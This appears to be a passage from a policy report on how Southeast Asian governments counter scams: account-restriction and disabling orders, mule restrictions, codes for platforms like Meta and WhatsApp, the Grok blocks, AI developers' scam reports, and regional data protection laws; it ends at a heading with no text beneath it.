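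In Singapore, police decide whether to block an account, and the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill, which parliament debated in September 2026, would let them act earlier. They could order a firm to disable an account as soon as they suspect that someone will use it for a scam. Goh (2026) explained in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* that this threshold is lower than the existing one in criminal procedure law, so police could act before any victim has paid. An order could name an account or set criteria for the firm to identify suspicious accounts itself. It could last up to 30 days and be extended once by up to 30 more.

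### Victims who do not believe the warning

Sometimes police find a victim in time, but the victim refuses to stop sending money. In January 2025, Sun (2025) told parliament in *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* about a 64-year-old woman who had fallen in love online with a man who said he worked on an oil rig. For about two years she sent him money for equipment and workers' pay, although her family and the police told her that he was a scammer. She had lost about S$400,000 by the time they convinced her. Neither the police nor her bank had the legal power to stop the payments.

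Police in Singapore can now issue a restriction order on a scam victim's bank accounts, which normally goes to the seven banks that hold most of the country's consumer accounts. The victim can apply for a fixed sum for living expenses, collect it at a branch, and ask for more by showing a bill. The order does not cover cryptocurrency exchanges, remittance companies or e-wallets, so it cannot protect savings already moved there.

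The objection to these orders is that adults may spend their own money as they like, even foolishly. Hazel Poa, a member of parliament, proposed letting people opt out of the scheme. Sun, a minister of state for home affairs, replied in her closing speech that the orders already balance protection against autonomy because police use them only as a last resort and for a limited time. An order must lapse after about six months, even if the victim still intends to pay, and the victim is then responsible. She also argued that scams harm others besides the victim, since relatives and the state often have to support victims afterwards.

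Her reply is strong against an opt-out that someone could sign in the middle of a scam, because scammers already coach victims on what to tell bank staff and would add the form to the script. It is weaker against an opt-out that a person signed years earlier, before any scammer was involved. That person made an informed choice to accept the risk, and the time limit is not a reason for the state to override it. A better reply would be that people who sign probably overestimate how well they would spot a scam, as most victims presumably did.

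A victim can appeal against a restriction order only to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, and the order stays in force during the appeal. It also covers joint accounts, even those that need every holder's signature, because banks said that exempting them would be difficult. A husband's own money can therefore be restricted because his wife is caught in an online romance scam, although police say they will help him get access to it.

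Police issued 18 orders in the first year, far fewer than the five to ten a month the government had expected. The possibility of an order may help officers persuade victims without one, or officers may be reluctant to impose one on someone who has committed no crime. About 90% of respondents to the public consultation supported the law, but people who answer such consultations are not a cross-section of the public, and some may have seen a relative lose money.

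### People who lent their accounts

Since October 2025, Singapore's Facility Restriction Framework has limited the banking, phone and digital identity services available to people who have been warned, fined, charged or convicted over mule offences, and to some who are still under investigation. By 30 June 2026 the restrictions covered 1,423 people who had supplied bank accounts, 1,439 who had supplied phone lines and 53 companies. During 2026 the government extended the restrictions to new cryptocurrency accounts and to the use of Singpass, the national digital identity, to open bank accounts, take out phone lines or register companies.

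Banks and phone companies currently apply these limits voluntarily or because their own regulators require it. Under the bill, police could compel them with a service limitation order. In his closing speech, Goh, a senior minister of state for home affairs, said that first-time mules would generally face one year of restrictions. He gave the example of a woman who received a warning in 2024 for lending out her bank account. Although that account was closed, she then let scammers use her accounts at two other banks, and one of those accounts received S$8,000 from another victim.

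People under these orders could still bank in person at a branch and receive their salaries and government payments. Banks can also refuse or close a mule's account on their own initiative, and in 2025 the major retail banks offered close to 8,300 limited accounts to people in that position. Goh said that from October 2026 the local banks would offer a basic account to every affected citizen or permanent resident, with a few exceptions such as people under United Nations sanctions.

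### Finding accounts that nobody has reported

Centres that wait for victims to report scams act on accounts that have already received stolen money. Singapore is trying to find accounts that have not yet received any through the National Scams List, a platform where police and companies share information about suspicious accounts. In a trial, police gave selected banks the numbers and holders' details of scam-linked accounts. Police say that for each account they shared, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported. Goh described the result as an average of one additional account, which would mean that some leads produced several and others none.

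The bill would extend this to phone companies, online services and cryptocurrency firms through a process that Goh called "fanning out". When police order a bank to disable an account, they can tell other firms about it. Those firms look for related accounts, such as ones that have sent money to it or received money from it, and report any that meet the police's conditions. Police assess these and pass them on, and the cycle repeats. If each round found one new account for every account already identified, 100 accounts would become 800 after three rounds.

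Tracing mule accounts through their transactions would also spread mistakes from one account to the next. An account that has exchanged money with a mule may belong to another mule, or to someone who made an ordinary sale to the mule. The evidence is likely to weaken as the search moves further from the first confirmed scam, so its accuracy depends heavily on how carefully police assess each round before starting the next.

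To get companies to take part, the bill protects them from civil and criminal liability when they comply with an order in good faith and with reasonable care. A bank that voluntarily disables an account for up to 30 days based on shared information is also protected from civil claims. Leaking the information would be an offence. The authorities will not tell people that firms have received their details, because this could alert the scammers.

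In May 2026 MAS began a separate trial with data from five banks, the police and the government's technology agency to see whether AI could identify risky transactions and accounts earlier, as The Star's *Singapore's regulator works with banks, agencies to use AI* (2026) reported. Criminals might use a mule account to collect money from customers of five banks in one morning and empty it by noon. Each bank would see only one payment to a stranger, but a model with data from all five could detect the whole pattern.

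Pooling payment records creates a privacy risk. According to Fintech News Singapore, each account number is hashed into a code that only the bank that supplied the number can trace back. Only authorised staff can see the data, in a monitored environment, and MAS will delete it when the project ends. A permanent system could not rely on deletion in the same way, because it would need a steady supply of recent payment records.

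Singapore's government now wants a permanent system. On 18 November the deputy prime minister and MAS chairman, Gan Kim Yong, announced a national effort to use AI against financial crime (Chiang, 2026, *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*). He said that Singapore could not reduce the risk "if each institution sees only its part of the transaction chain". The five-bank trial was still under way when he spoke, and MAS will not start a design study until early 2027. The study is meant to settle how the permanent system would work and who would run it.

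Singapore's government uses machine learning in Singpass to examine about three million transactions a day for signs that someone has stolen or lent out an identity. Information from Singpass helped police find a gang running job scams, and led to five arrests and investigations into 20 accounts.

Indonesia plans to give the public some of the same information. Akhir (2026), in *Anti-Scam OJK Dapat Bantu Masyarakat Verifikasi Transaksi, Bisa Cek Rekening Penipu*, reported in November that OJK intends to launch an app in which people can check an account, phone number or link before they pay. The centre has almost 1.5 million reported accounts on file to check against. The app would be least useful against a mule account that a gang is using for the first time, and it could falsely reassure a victim who finds no warning.

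### When banks freeze the wrong account

Freezing accounts quickly can harm innocent people. In September 2025, many Thais, including online sellers, discovered that their banks had frozen their accounts although they had done nothing wrong. If a mule uses stolen money to buy a phone from an honest shop, the money moves into the shop's account, and a bank tracing it may freeze that account. Some traders began to refuse bank transfers and ask for cash.

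The Bank of Thailand responded by having banks hold only the suspicious sum instead of the whole account, and by promising to release held money sooner. A seller with 200,000 baht in the bank who has received 3,000 baht from a mule would lose access to only the 3,000 baht. But a real mule can keep using the account for other victims' money. Banks therefore still need a way to tell a shop from a mule, and the payment linking either one to the scam may look the same.

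Singapore's proposed disabling orders would apply to the whole account, as Thailand's freezes did before the correction. When several members of parliament asked about innocent people, Goh replied that account holders could apply to the police for living expenses and bills such as rent. They could also appeal to the Commissioner of Police, who may appoint an officer of at least superintendent rank to decide. One member wanted an appeal body outside the police, and others wanted a fast track for people whose livelihoods were at stake. Goh said the government would announce the procedure and its timetable before the orders came into use. He worried that scammers would coach mules to win appeals.

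People whose bank disables an account without a police order would have less protection, because they could not appeal to the police and the bank itself would decide whether to restore the account. The bill lets the bank disable an account on suspicion alone and shields it from being sued for mistakes made despite taking care, so its main reason to correct errors quickly would be pressure from MAS. Members also asked the government to publish the number of orders, appeals and people left without a bank account, and Goh said it would consider this. Without those figures, it would be hard to tell whether Singapore was repeating Thailand's mistake.

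### When the money goes abroad

Police in one country cannot order a bank in another to freeze money. Their government can formally request legal assistance from the other government, but this can take months. Singapore set up FRONTIER+ in October 2024 so that anti-scam centres could contact each other directly and request a freeze under the other country's law. It now has 14 member jurisdictions, including the United States, which joined in the first half of 2026.

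Ten of them ran a joint operation in that period: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brunei, Hong Kong, Macau, South Korea, the Maldives and Canada. Across the ten, police investigated more than 7,500 people, arrested 3,000, and seized about S$207 million from over 101,000 frozen bank accounts. The average of roughly S$2,000 an account fits with gangs splitting money into small amounts and emptying accounts quickly. The police do not report how much of the seized money went back to victims.

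Cambodia, Vietnam and the Philippines did not take part in that operation. Recovering money sent to those countries depends more on arrangements between individual police forces, such as the one through which Singapore and Cambodia recovered US$12.8 million in October 2026. That money was stolen in a business email fraud, which a company may discover as soon as its real supplier asks to be paid. Cross-border freezing is likely to help least in long-running investment and romance scams, because victims may have sent their first payment months before they call the police.

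## What can regulators demand of foreign platforms and AI companies?

Freezing money helps only when a fraud has almost succeeded. The victim was deceived earlier by an advertisement, message or video call, usually on a service run by a company based in the United States or China. In 2025, 52% of the scam cases reported in Singapore took place on services that the government has designated under its Online Criminal Harms Act, according to *Combatting scams* (Lim, 2026). Facebook accounted for about 18% of all cases, and WhatsApp and Telegram together for about 23%.

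Some of these companies, including Meta, Google and TikTok, have large offices in Singapore. Others, such as Telegram, have little in the region that a court could seize. Few of them need a licence to reach users there, so regulators usually can't make them obey by threatening to close the business, as they can with banks.

Platforms also earn money from fraudsters. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, notes that advertising provides most of the revenue of the large companies that sell it. In November 2025 Reuters, citing internal documents, reported that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or US$16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive. Even a much smaller share would create a conflict of interest, because Meta loses money when it wrongly rejects an honest advertiser but doesn't bear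 the losses when it accepts a fraudulent one. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission said it had found millions of deceptive advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026).

AI developers have less to gain from fraud than platforms do, since a gang's subscriptions bring them little revenue. They struggle, however, to distinguish a scammer who wants a message translated from other users making the same request.

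### Singapore's orders to Meta, Apple and Google

Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act took effect in February 2024 and gives the police two kinds of power over online services. The first is to issue directions against particular content, for example to remove a post, block a website or take an app out of an app store. Lim describes this power in *Singapore passes law cracking down on online content in scams*. For most offences, the police must reasonably suspect that someone has committed the offence. For scams, they can act sooner, when they suspect that an account or website is part of the preparations. Teo (2023), then second minister for home affairs, explained these thresholds to parliament in *Online Criminal Harms Bill*.

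The second kind of power concerns a company's systems. The police can impose standing duties on designated services through codes of practice, or issue an implementation directive requiring one company to fix a specific problem.

Before using these powers, the government had tried persuasion. In February 2024 Sun Xueling, then a minister of state for home affairs, accused Meta of refusing to adopt stronger safeguards. Meta said it was disappointed by her remarks but was reviewing the ministry's proposals, according to Tech Edition (2025). The first codes followed in June 2024. The government was still willing to compromise, and waived one requirement for online marketplaces so that they could concentrate on verifying users, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Provisions in the Online Criminal Harms Act*. Meta later required Facebook's advertisers to upload government identity documents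 by the end of June 2025, according to Stomp's *Meta facing fine of up to $1m*.

Police issued the first directive on 24 September 2025. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025) explains that scammers had increasingly used videos and images of senior officials in fake Facebook advertisements and profiles. Meta had six days to introduce measures against this impersonation or face a fine of up to S$1 million. According to Shanmugam, in *Whether Meta Complied with Implementation Directive*, the measures included removing fake accounts and stopping the use of key office holders' photos and videos in scam advertisements. TechNadu's *Singapore Orders Meta to Implement Facebook Anti-Scam Measures* quoted a company spokesperson as saying that Meta already had specialised systems, including facial recognition, to detect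 impersonation.

Scams using the listed officials' faces became less common on Facebook, but scammers switched to impersonating people who were not on the list. Police therefore issued a second directive to Meta on 27 January 2026, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026). The new directive required stronger facial recognition in Singapore and covered impersonation of a wider range of people.

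Facial recognition suits this problem better than deepfake detection because it does not have to decide whether a video is genuine. Meta's system, announced in 2024, compares the face in a suspicious advertisement with a public figure's profile photos. If they match and the advertisement is a scam, Meta blocks it. A better deepfake is easier to match. But the system needs reference photos, so it protects a minister from impersonation more easily than it protects a victim's relative.

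The police credit the directives with reducing impersonation scams on Facebook, according to the Straits Times article *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws* (Sun, 2026). The article also reports that scams impersonating government officials fell from 1,772 in the first half of 2025 to 1,363 a year later. That count includes every channel, and most of these scams involve phone calls, so it is weak evidence of a change on Facebook.

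The order to Apple and Google, announced on 25 November 2025, concerned the sender names shown on messages. Government agencies in Singapore send texts under the registered name "gov.sg", which nobody else can use. But China Daily (2025) explained that iMessage and Google Messages can also send messages over the internet, where the register does not apply. Police told both companies to stop accounts from posing as government agencies or to filter out their messages, and to show an unknown sender's phone number more prominently than the name the sender had chosen. The companies had until the end of November, and both said they would comply.

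This left out scammers who did not use a government name. In the first half of 2026, the Singapore Police Force still saw iMessage scams in which senders posed as couriers, using overseas numbers or email addresses made of random characters.

### The codes of August 2026

The three codes that police issued on 17 August 2026 turn several of these one-off orders into general duties. Rajah & Tann Asia's *SPF Issues New and Enhanced Codes of Practice* lists the services the codes cover.

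| Code | Services | Main duties against fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging and conferencing | WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, iMessage, FaceTime, Google Messages, Google Meet | Keep accounts from using government names and logos; remove impersonations of public figures; warn users about suspicious strangers |
| Social media | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok | Check advertisers against government records; review advertisements before publishing them; accept financial advertisements only from licensed firms |
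| E-commerce | Carousell, Facebook Marketplace, Facebook Business Pages | Check sellers against government records; offer payment that reaches the seller only after delivery; follow similar advertising rules |

Messaging services had to block the misuse of government names by 30 September 2026. The deadline for nearly everything else is 31 January 2027.

The S$4.9 million fraud with the fake prime minister illustrates the reach of the messaging code. It began with a WhatsApp message carrying the photo of the Secretary to the Cabinet. The code, published by the Singapore Police Force, requires WhatsApp to detect and remove accounts that impersonate public figures. The police can also decide which names and pictures users see on messages from strangers, so they could require WhatsApp to hide the photo until the user saves the contact. The consent rule applies when a stranger adds someone to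 a group or channel, so a direct message like this one would still arrive, though with a warning if the sender looked suspicious.

The meeting itself took place on Zoom, which is not one of the seven designated services. The code therefore doesn't require Zoom to act against a deepfake of the prime minister, although it does require Google Meet to. The government can designate more services, but a gang can quickly switch to one that isn't covered.

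Encryption limits what the designated services can do. WhatsApp cannot read its users' messages or watch their calls, and the government said in 2023 that the Act would not require companies to break end-to-end encryption. WhatsApp can still see, for example, when a week-old account has contacted 400 strangers, and it can examine profile photos and user reports. The code relies on this kind of evidence. Services must act on reports within 24 hours, limit how many conversations a suspicious account can start, and show details such as an unknown account's age and country of registration.

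The most promising advertising rule is in the Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Social Media Services* (2026), which lets platforms show people in Singapore advertisements for financial products only if the advertiser holds a licence from MAS or another local authority, or acts for a firm that does. The rule does not depend on detecting synthetic content, so it bars unlicensed advertisers however convincing their deepfakes are.

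Fraudsters can get round the rule by hijacking a licensed firm's account or by advertising something that is not quite a financial product. Police have already seen scammers pose as a university or a trading app, offer free investment tips, and invite anyone who responds into a WhatsApp group full of fake investors. A platform that reads the rule literally might decide that free tips need no licence. It would then have to rely on its separate duty to reject any advertisement it has reason to suspect.

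Like Singapore's other anti-scam powers, the codes apply whether or not a scammer used AI, as Goh confirmed in parliament.

### A penalty of up to S$10 million

Until the 2026 amendments, a platform that broke a code first received a notice to fix the breach. A court could fine it only if it ignored the notice, up to S$1 million plus S$100,000 for each further day after conviction. Parliament unanimously passed the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill on 9 September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities* (2026). The bill lets the police office that administers the Act impose a penalty of up to S$10 million itself. It also lets a court impose the same maximum for ignoring a notice or order, plus S$300,000 a day. Singapore's acts usually take effect on a date that a minister chooses, so passing the bill did not by itself bring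 in the new penalties.

A company will have at least seven days to argue against a penalty. It can then appeal to the Minister for Home Affairs, whose decision is final. This process is quicker than a trial, but the minister also oversees the office that imposed the penalty.

S$10 million is the highest fixed penalty in Singapore's statute book, but it equals only about 25 minutes of Meta's 2024 revenue of US$164.5 billion. The authority may be able to impose it repeatedly, since Goh said that each failure to achieve a required outcome may count as a separate instance. If the authority treated 20 fraudulent advertisements as 20 instances, the maximum penalty would be S$200 million. But the codes require "all reasonable steps", so a company could argue that it broke no rule if an advertisement got past a good system.

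Elysa Chen, a member of parliament, asked whether the penalties could go to victims and whether victims could sue platforms that broke the rules. Goh said both questions fell outside the bill. Platforms therefore have duties to the state but not to victims, and unlike banks and telecom firms, they are not part of Singapore's loss-sharing framework.

### Malaysia's licences and Online Safety Act

Malaysia has tried to give its regulator the kind of authority over social media that a central bank has over banks. Since 1 January 2025, social media and messaging services with at least eight million users in the country have needed a licence from the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC). TikTok and WeChat obtained theirs in time. X said it had fewer than eight million Malaysian users, and Google questioned whether the rule suited YouTube. The government then changed the law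 so that, from 1 January 2026, every service above the threshold is treated as licensed. A company can no longer avoid the duties by not applying, but the regulator still has to collect any penalty, and the company may keep its money outside Malaysia.

The Online Safety Act 2025, which took effect on the same day, requires licensed services to reduce the risk that users come across harmful content, give them a way to report it, and submit an online safety plan. The Act puts financial fraud in the most serious category of harmful content, alongside child sexual abuse material. Services must have a mechanism for making content in this category inaccessible. The maximum penalty for failing in these duties is RM10 million (about US$2.5 million).

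A deepfake of a business leader promoting a fake investment falls under the Act because it is fraud. The Act could help remove the Facebook advertisement that starts an investment scam, but it excludes private messaging, so it doesn't cover the weeks of WhatsApp conversation that follow. Singapore's messaging code covers that stage, at least formally.

### Blocking and takedown in Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam

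Indonesia's digital ministry can block almost any online service. A 2020 regulation requires foreign services to register with the ministry, which can block those that do not. In July 2022 it briefly blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the game shop Steam for failing to register. Registered services must remove prohibited content within 24 hours of an order, or within four hours in urgent cases. The ministry uses these powers mainly against gambling, pornography and fraud.

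In Thailand, the digital ministry can ask a court to block content under the Computer Crime Act, and under a 2022 ministerial notice, platforms must act on a complaint within 24 hours to avoid liability. Since a 2025 amendment to the technology crime decree, platforms may also have to share victims' losses.

The ministry had already made a much bigger threat in August 2023, when the digital minister, Chaiwut Thanakamanusorn, said that fraudulent Facebook advertisements had deceived more than 200,000 people and that he would ask a court to shut Facebook down in Thailand. Facebook stayed online. Meta presumably knew that a shutdown would have cut off millions of Thais, including the small businesses that sell through the site.

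Vietnam's Decree 147, in force since December 2024, applies to foreign services that receive at least 100,000 visits a month from Vietnam. These services must verify users by phone number or identity number and remove illegal content within 24 hours of an official request. Verification could make it harder to run large numbers of fake accounts, though gangs can rent verified accounts, as they rent bank accounts.

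Vietnam has also been more willing than its neighbours to block a major service. In May 2025 the government told telecom companies to block Telegram. Officials said 68% of the 9,600 Telegram channels and groups in the country had broken the law, citing fraud and drug dealing among other offences. They accused the company of not cooperating. Telegram said it was surprised by the decision and had answered legal requests on time. The accusations also included groups spreading anti-state material, so it is hard to judge how much the decision had to do with fraud.

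### The restrictions on Grok

All these rules apply to services that carry messages or advertisements. Governments in the region have rarely acted against an AI product itself. The clearest case involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI and built into the social network X. At the end of 2025, users began asking Grok to alter photos of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or nearly naked. Grok posted many of the results publicly.

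Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed the next day. Malaysia's regulator had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. It said their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse and did not address the risks in the tool's design. The Philippines also briefly blocked Grok.

X had limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it said it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit photos of real people into revealing clothing, and would block users from generating such images where they were illegal. Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, on condition that the company kept its commitments. Regulators in Britain, the European Union, India and California had been pressing the company at the same time, so the Southeast Asian blocks do not fully explain the changes.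 Still, Indonesia and Malaysia acted within days and kept access closed until the company had promised specific changes.

Blocking a chatbot would be much less effective against fraud. Grok's images were public and plainly harmful, and a filter on one kind of request could stop most of them. When a scam worker in Cambodia asks a chatbot to make a message sound warmer, the request looks innocent and nobody outside the company can see the exchange. A Malaysian block would not affect that worker, because it applies to users in Malaysia, but it would cut off Malaysians who use the chatbot for their jobs.

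Blocking might help with tools that copy a particular person's face or voice. A government could demand that a commercial voice-cloning service obtain the speaker's consent, or refuse to imitate the prime minister, and threaten to block the service if it did not comply. Some gangs would then have to use less convenient tools, but those that run an open-weight model themselves would be unaffected.

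### What AI developers do on their own

OpenAI has published the most about fraud in the region. In February 2025 it reported banning accounts, probably based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to translate and write messages for romance and investment scams. In June it described another operation, also probably Cambodian, that offered people high pay for trivial online tasks and then asked them to deposit money. Its October 2025 report covered scam centres in Cambodia and Myanmar. A February 2026 report described a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men.

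OpenAI has shared its findings with other companies. In August 2025 Meta said that it had worked with OpenAI to disrupt a Cambodian scam centre whose workers used ChatGPT to write an opening text message with a link to WhatsApp. The workers then moved victims to Telegram and asked them to like TikTok videos for money, so no single company could see the whole sequence. Meta also said that WhatsApp had removed 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025.

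Anthropic reported in the same month that a Telegram bot built for romance scammers had more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot used several AI models and recommended Claude for emotionally intelligent replies. Anthropic can ban the person who runs such a bot, but the bot's users have no Anthropic accounts to close.

These reports show that developers can find some organised fraud, but not how much they miss. Scam workers interviewed by Gressel and colleagues relied on ChatGPT, which suggests that bans had not put it out of reach. A banned user can open a new account or switch to another model. Bans may be more useful for the evidence they produce, such as payment details, internet addresses and a log of every request, which police could use to link a compound to its victims.

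It is unclear how much of that evidence reaches police in Southeast Asia. OpenAI says it shares information with law enforcement where appropriate, but its published cases give far more detail about cooperation with other companies. In Singapore, WhatsApp must tell police about new scam trends, keep data on reported accounts for at least 90 days, and submit a yearly report. AI developers have no such duties under the codes, because none of the services designated under the Act is a chatbot or a voice-cloning tool.

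Regulators could ask AI companies for similar reporting, and perhaps for tests of how their models respond to scams. Squire's furniture experiment suggests that such tests would show real differences between models. Setting a minimum standard would be harder for romance scams, where each message may look harmless.

### Weak enforcement and the risk to speech

Some critics of these powers say governments do too little with them. Facebook Marketplace came last in Singapore's safety ratings for online marketplaces four years running, and in his speeches on the 2026 bill Goh mentioned no case of a court fining a platform. He defended letting the police office impose penalties directly, arguing that prosecution is inefficient for less serious breaches. He also said the government wants platforms to correct their failures and intends to keep working with them.

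Cooperation has produced some results. CNA's *Meta takes action against 3.7 million scam-linked 'shell pages' and accounts* (2026) reports that Meta acted against them in September 2026 in a partnership with Singapore's police. Meta says it is moving from removing individual accounts to dismantling whole networks. The effect is hard to judge without knowing how many such pages remained or how quickly the gangs replaced them. Meta may find cooperation cheaper than a penalty that police could repeat.

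Market size affects how much a government can demand. Singapore has about six million people, and losing them would barely reduce a global platform's revenue. Companies may worry more that other countries will copy its rules. Trade can also limit what a government asks for. In an October 2025 agreement with the United States, Malaysia promised not to make American social media companies pay part of their local revenue into a domestic fund. The promise did not affect Malaysia's licensing rules, but it shows that a dispute with a platform can also become one with Washington.

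The other complaint is that governments can use the same powers to silence critics. In early 2020, according to Reuters, Facebook's servers in Vietnam went offline for about seven weeks until the company agreed to restrict more posts the government considered anti-state. Facebook said it complied reluctantly to keep its services available. Vietnam can force a foreign platform to give way, even one that earns most of its revenue elsewhere, because it is willing to slow or cut off a service its own citizens depend on.

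Indonesia and Malaysia provide milder examples. Indonesia suspended TikTok's registration in October 2025 because the company had not handed over all the data the ministry wanted about livestreaming during protests in August, and restored it once TikTok did. In June 2025 Malaysia's regulator sued Telegram over two channels that it accused of undermining trust in national institutions. Licensing powers that let regulators act against fraud also let them take actions like these.

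Singapore's opposition has judged each law separately. In 2023 its leader, Pritam Singh, backed the Online Criminal Harms Bill but restated why his party had opposed earlier laws on online content (Singh, *On the Online Criminal Harms Bill*). The resulting Act applies only to listed crimes, which makes it easier to defend than a law against falsehoods. Members of parliament raised the risk of overreach again in 2025, when they debated a separate law that created an agency to help victims of online harm (Viet Nam News, *Singapore Parliament passes online harms bill*, 2025).

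The 2026 amendments let a computer program, including one that uses AI, issue directions to block or remove content. The head of the agency is responsible for the program, and people review cases where its result is less certain. Anyone affected can ask an officer to reconsider a direction and then appeal to a tribunal headed by a judge or magistrate.

Goh defended the accuracy of existing directions by noting that police had issued more than 70,000 website-blocking directions in 2026 and received only six requests to reconsider. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because scammers have no reason to appeal when they can register a new address, and the owner of a small foreign website may never learn that Singapore has blocked it. Auditing a random sample of blocked sites would give a better estimate of the error rate. The government says it will carry out audit checks. Asked by opposition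 member He Ting Ru whether the government would publish the program's performance figures, Goh said it would consider the suggestion.

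## What do data protection authorities do about it?

Online safety rules limit how fraudsters reach people, while data protection law deals with how they get people's details in the first place. Data protection authorities can make companies guard this information and report its loss. A caller who knows someone's name, address and last purchase can sound like the shop that sold it. A copy of an identity document helps a criminal apply for a loan in its owner's name, and a stolen face recording can help defeat a bank's face check years later.

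### From a customer list to a phone call

A Thai case shows an unusually clear link between a data leak and later fraud. Twenty-three customers of an online retailer complained to the office of Thailand's Personal Data Protection Committee that callers posing as the retailer's employees had misled and harmed them. The callers knew their full names, addresses and contact details, according to IAPP's *First fine imposed under Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act*. Mondaq's *PDPC fines major IT products retailer THB 7 million following data breach* names the company as J.I.B. Computer Group and reports that its data had reached a call-centre group known for fraud.

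Such links are hard to prove because callers do not reveal where they got a name, and several companies may have leaked the same person's details. Here the victims had one retailer in common, and the callers impersonated its staff.

On 21 August 2024 Thailand's data protection committee fined a company 7 million baht (about US$205,000), the first administrative fine under the country's 2019 data protection act. According to DLA Piper's *First PDPA enforcement in Thailand* (2024), the company held data on more than 100,000 customers but had inadequate security and no data protection officer, the employee responsible for compliance. The fine was the maximum for its offences, but it came to less than 70 baht (about US$2) per customer. The money went to the state, so customers who wanted compensation would have had to sue.

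### Six laws compared

The table covers the six countries with a general data protection law. Vietnam's entry is for its new law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The last column goes up to the end of 2025.

| Country | Reporting a serious leak to the authority | Face data | Highest fine for a company | Independent authority? | Fines so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Within 3 days of judging it serious | No special legal category; guidance asks for extra care | S$1 million, or 10% of local turnover if higher | No, part of IMDA | Many; the largest was S$750,000 |
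| Malaysia | Within 72 hours | Sensitive data since April 2025 | RM1 million | No, under the digital ministry | Few |
| Indonesia | Within 72 hours | "Specific" data, with stricter duties | 2% of annual revenue | Does not exist yet | None announced |
| Thailand | Within 72 hours | Sensitive data; usually needs explicit consent | 5 million baht per offence | Partly; tied to the digital ministry | About 21.5 million baht in total |
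| Philippines | Within 72 hours | Not on the law's list of sensitive data | 5 million pesos per act | Yes | Few |
| Vietnam | Within 72 hours | Sensitive data | 3 billion dong for most breaches; more for selling data or sending it abroad illegally | No, the police ministry | None announced under the new law |

The Philippine rule on reporting leaks is the most directly designed around fraud. A company must report a leak when an unauthorised person has probably obtained information that could enable identity fraud and there is a real risk of serious harm. The National Privacy Commission's list of such information includes login details, biometric data and copies of identity documents. A company may therefore have to report a leak of face recordings, even though the law does not list biometric data as sensitive.

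Malaysia and Thailand give face data stronger protection than ordinary personal data, but their definitions leave out much of what a fraudster needs. The stricter rules cover data produced by technical processing, such as the list of numbers that face-matching software derives from a selfie. A photo on a company's website counts only as ordinary personal data, even though a face-swapping tool can work from it.

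A data protection regulator's independence matters most when the state loses the data. Singapore's and Malaysia's data protection acts do not apply to government agencies, which follow separate rules. Thailand's act does cover them, and its data protection committee has used it against one. Tilleke & Gibbins' *More than a warning* describes eight new fines in five cases, announced on 1 August 2025. In one case, attackers had broken into a state agency's web application, and the data of 200,000 people was later sold. The power to penalise government agencies is useful because their databases hold the identity numbers and addresses that make an impostor convincing.

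### Indonesia's missing authority

Indonesia passed its Personal Data Protection Law in 2022, and companies had until October 2024 to comply. Article 58 requires the president to establish an authority to supervise them. By early December 2026 the government had not announced its creation, so the authority still did not exist.

Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026) describes the delay in setting up Indonesia's data protection authority. In late 2022, officials began drafting the presidential regulation that would create it. The president gave permission to proceed in March 2025, a committee of several ministries discussed the draft until September, and the law ministry then began checking it against other legislation. Antara News' *Indonesia to set up independent personal data protection agency* (2026) reported that the government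 was still "finalizing" the authority in July 2026. On 4 November, Muchtarul Huda, an official of the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, said the draft was in its final stage and with the president. But *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates* (2026), by the law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, had already reported in March that it was awaiting presidential approval.

*Kebuntuan Pembentukan Lembaga Pelindungan Data Pribadi dan Implikasinya terhadap Efektivitas UU PDP* (2026), an Indonesian journal article, attributed the delay to the lack of a government regulation to implement the law. That explanation no longer holds, because Indonesia signed one, Regulation 33, on 16 July 2026. However, The Star's *New rules likely to unlock cross-border data flows* (2026) pointed out that no one was in place to enforce the regulation as the law intended.

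For now the ministry supervises data protection through its Directorate General of Digital Space Supervision, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). Prayoga (2026) reports in *CIPS Desak Pemerintah Operasikan Otoritas Pengawas Pelindungan Data Pribadi* that it does so under more general rules on electronic systems. The Center for Indonesian Policy Studies, a think tank, wants an authority with a clear mandate to check compliance, give technical guidance and handle complaints from the public.

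Under the draft, the authority would report to the president through the ministry, though the ministry would not direct the authority's daily work. The president would appoint the authority's head. The authority would start with staff from the ministry's data protection unit, which would let it begin work quickly, but its independence would depend heavily on how the ministry behaved.

A case in West Java shows why an independent regulator matters. In December 2026 someone claimed to have leaked 52.59 million population records, roughly one for every resident of the province. The provincial communications office called the claim unproven after a preliminary technical audit with the national cyber agency, according to Metro TV's *Diskominfo Jabar Bantah Klaim Kebocoran 52,59 Juta Data Kependudukan* (2026). The office may be right, since criminals often exaggerate or resell old data. But it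 is part of the government accused of losing the data, and there was no independent regulator to check its finding.

### What the gap means for a victim or a bank

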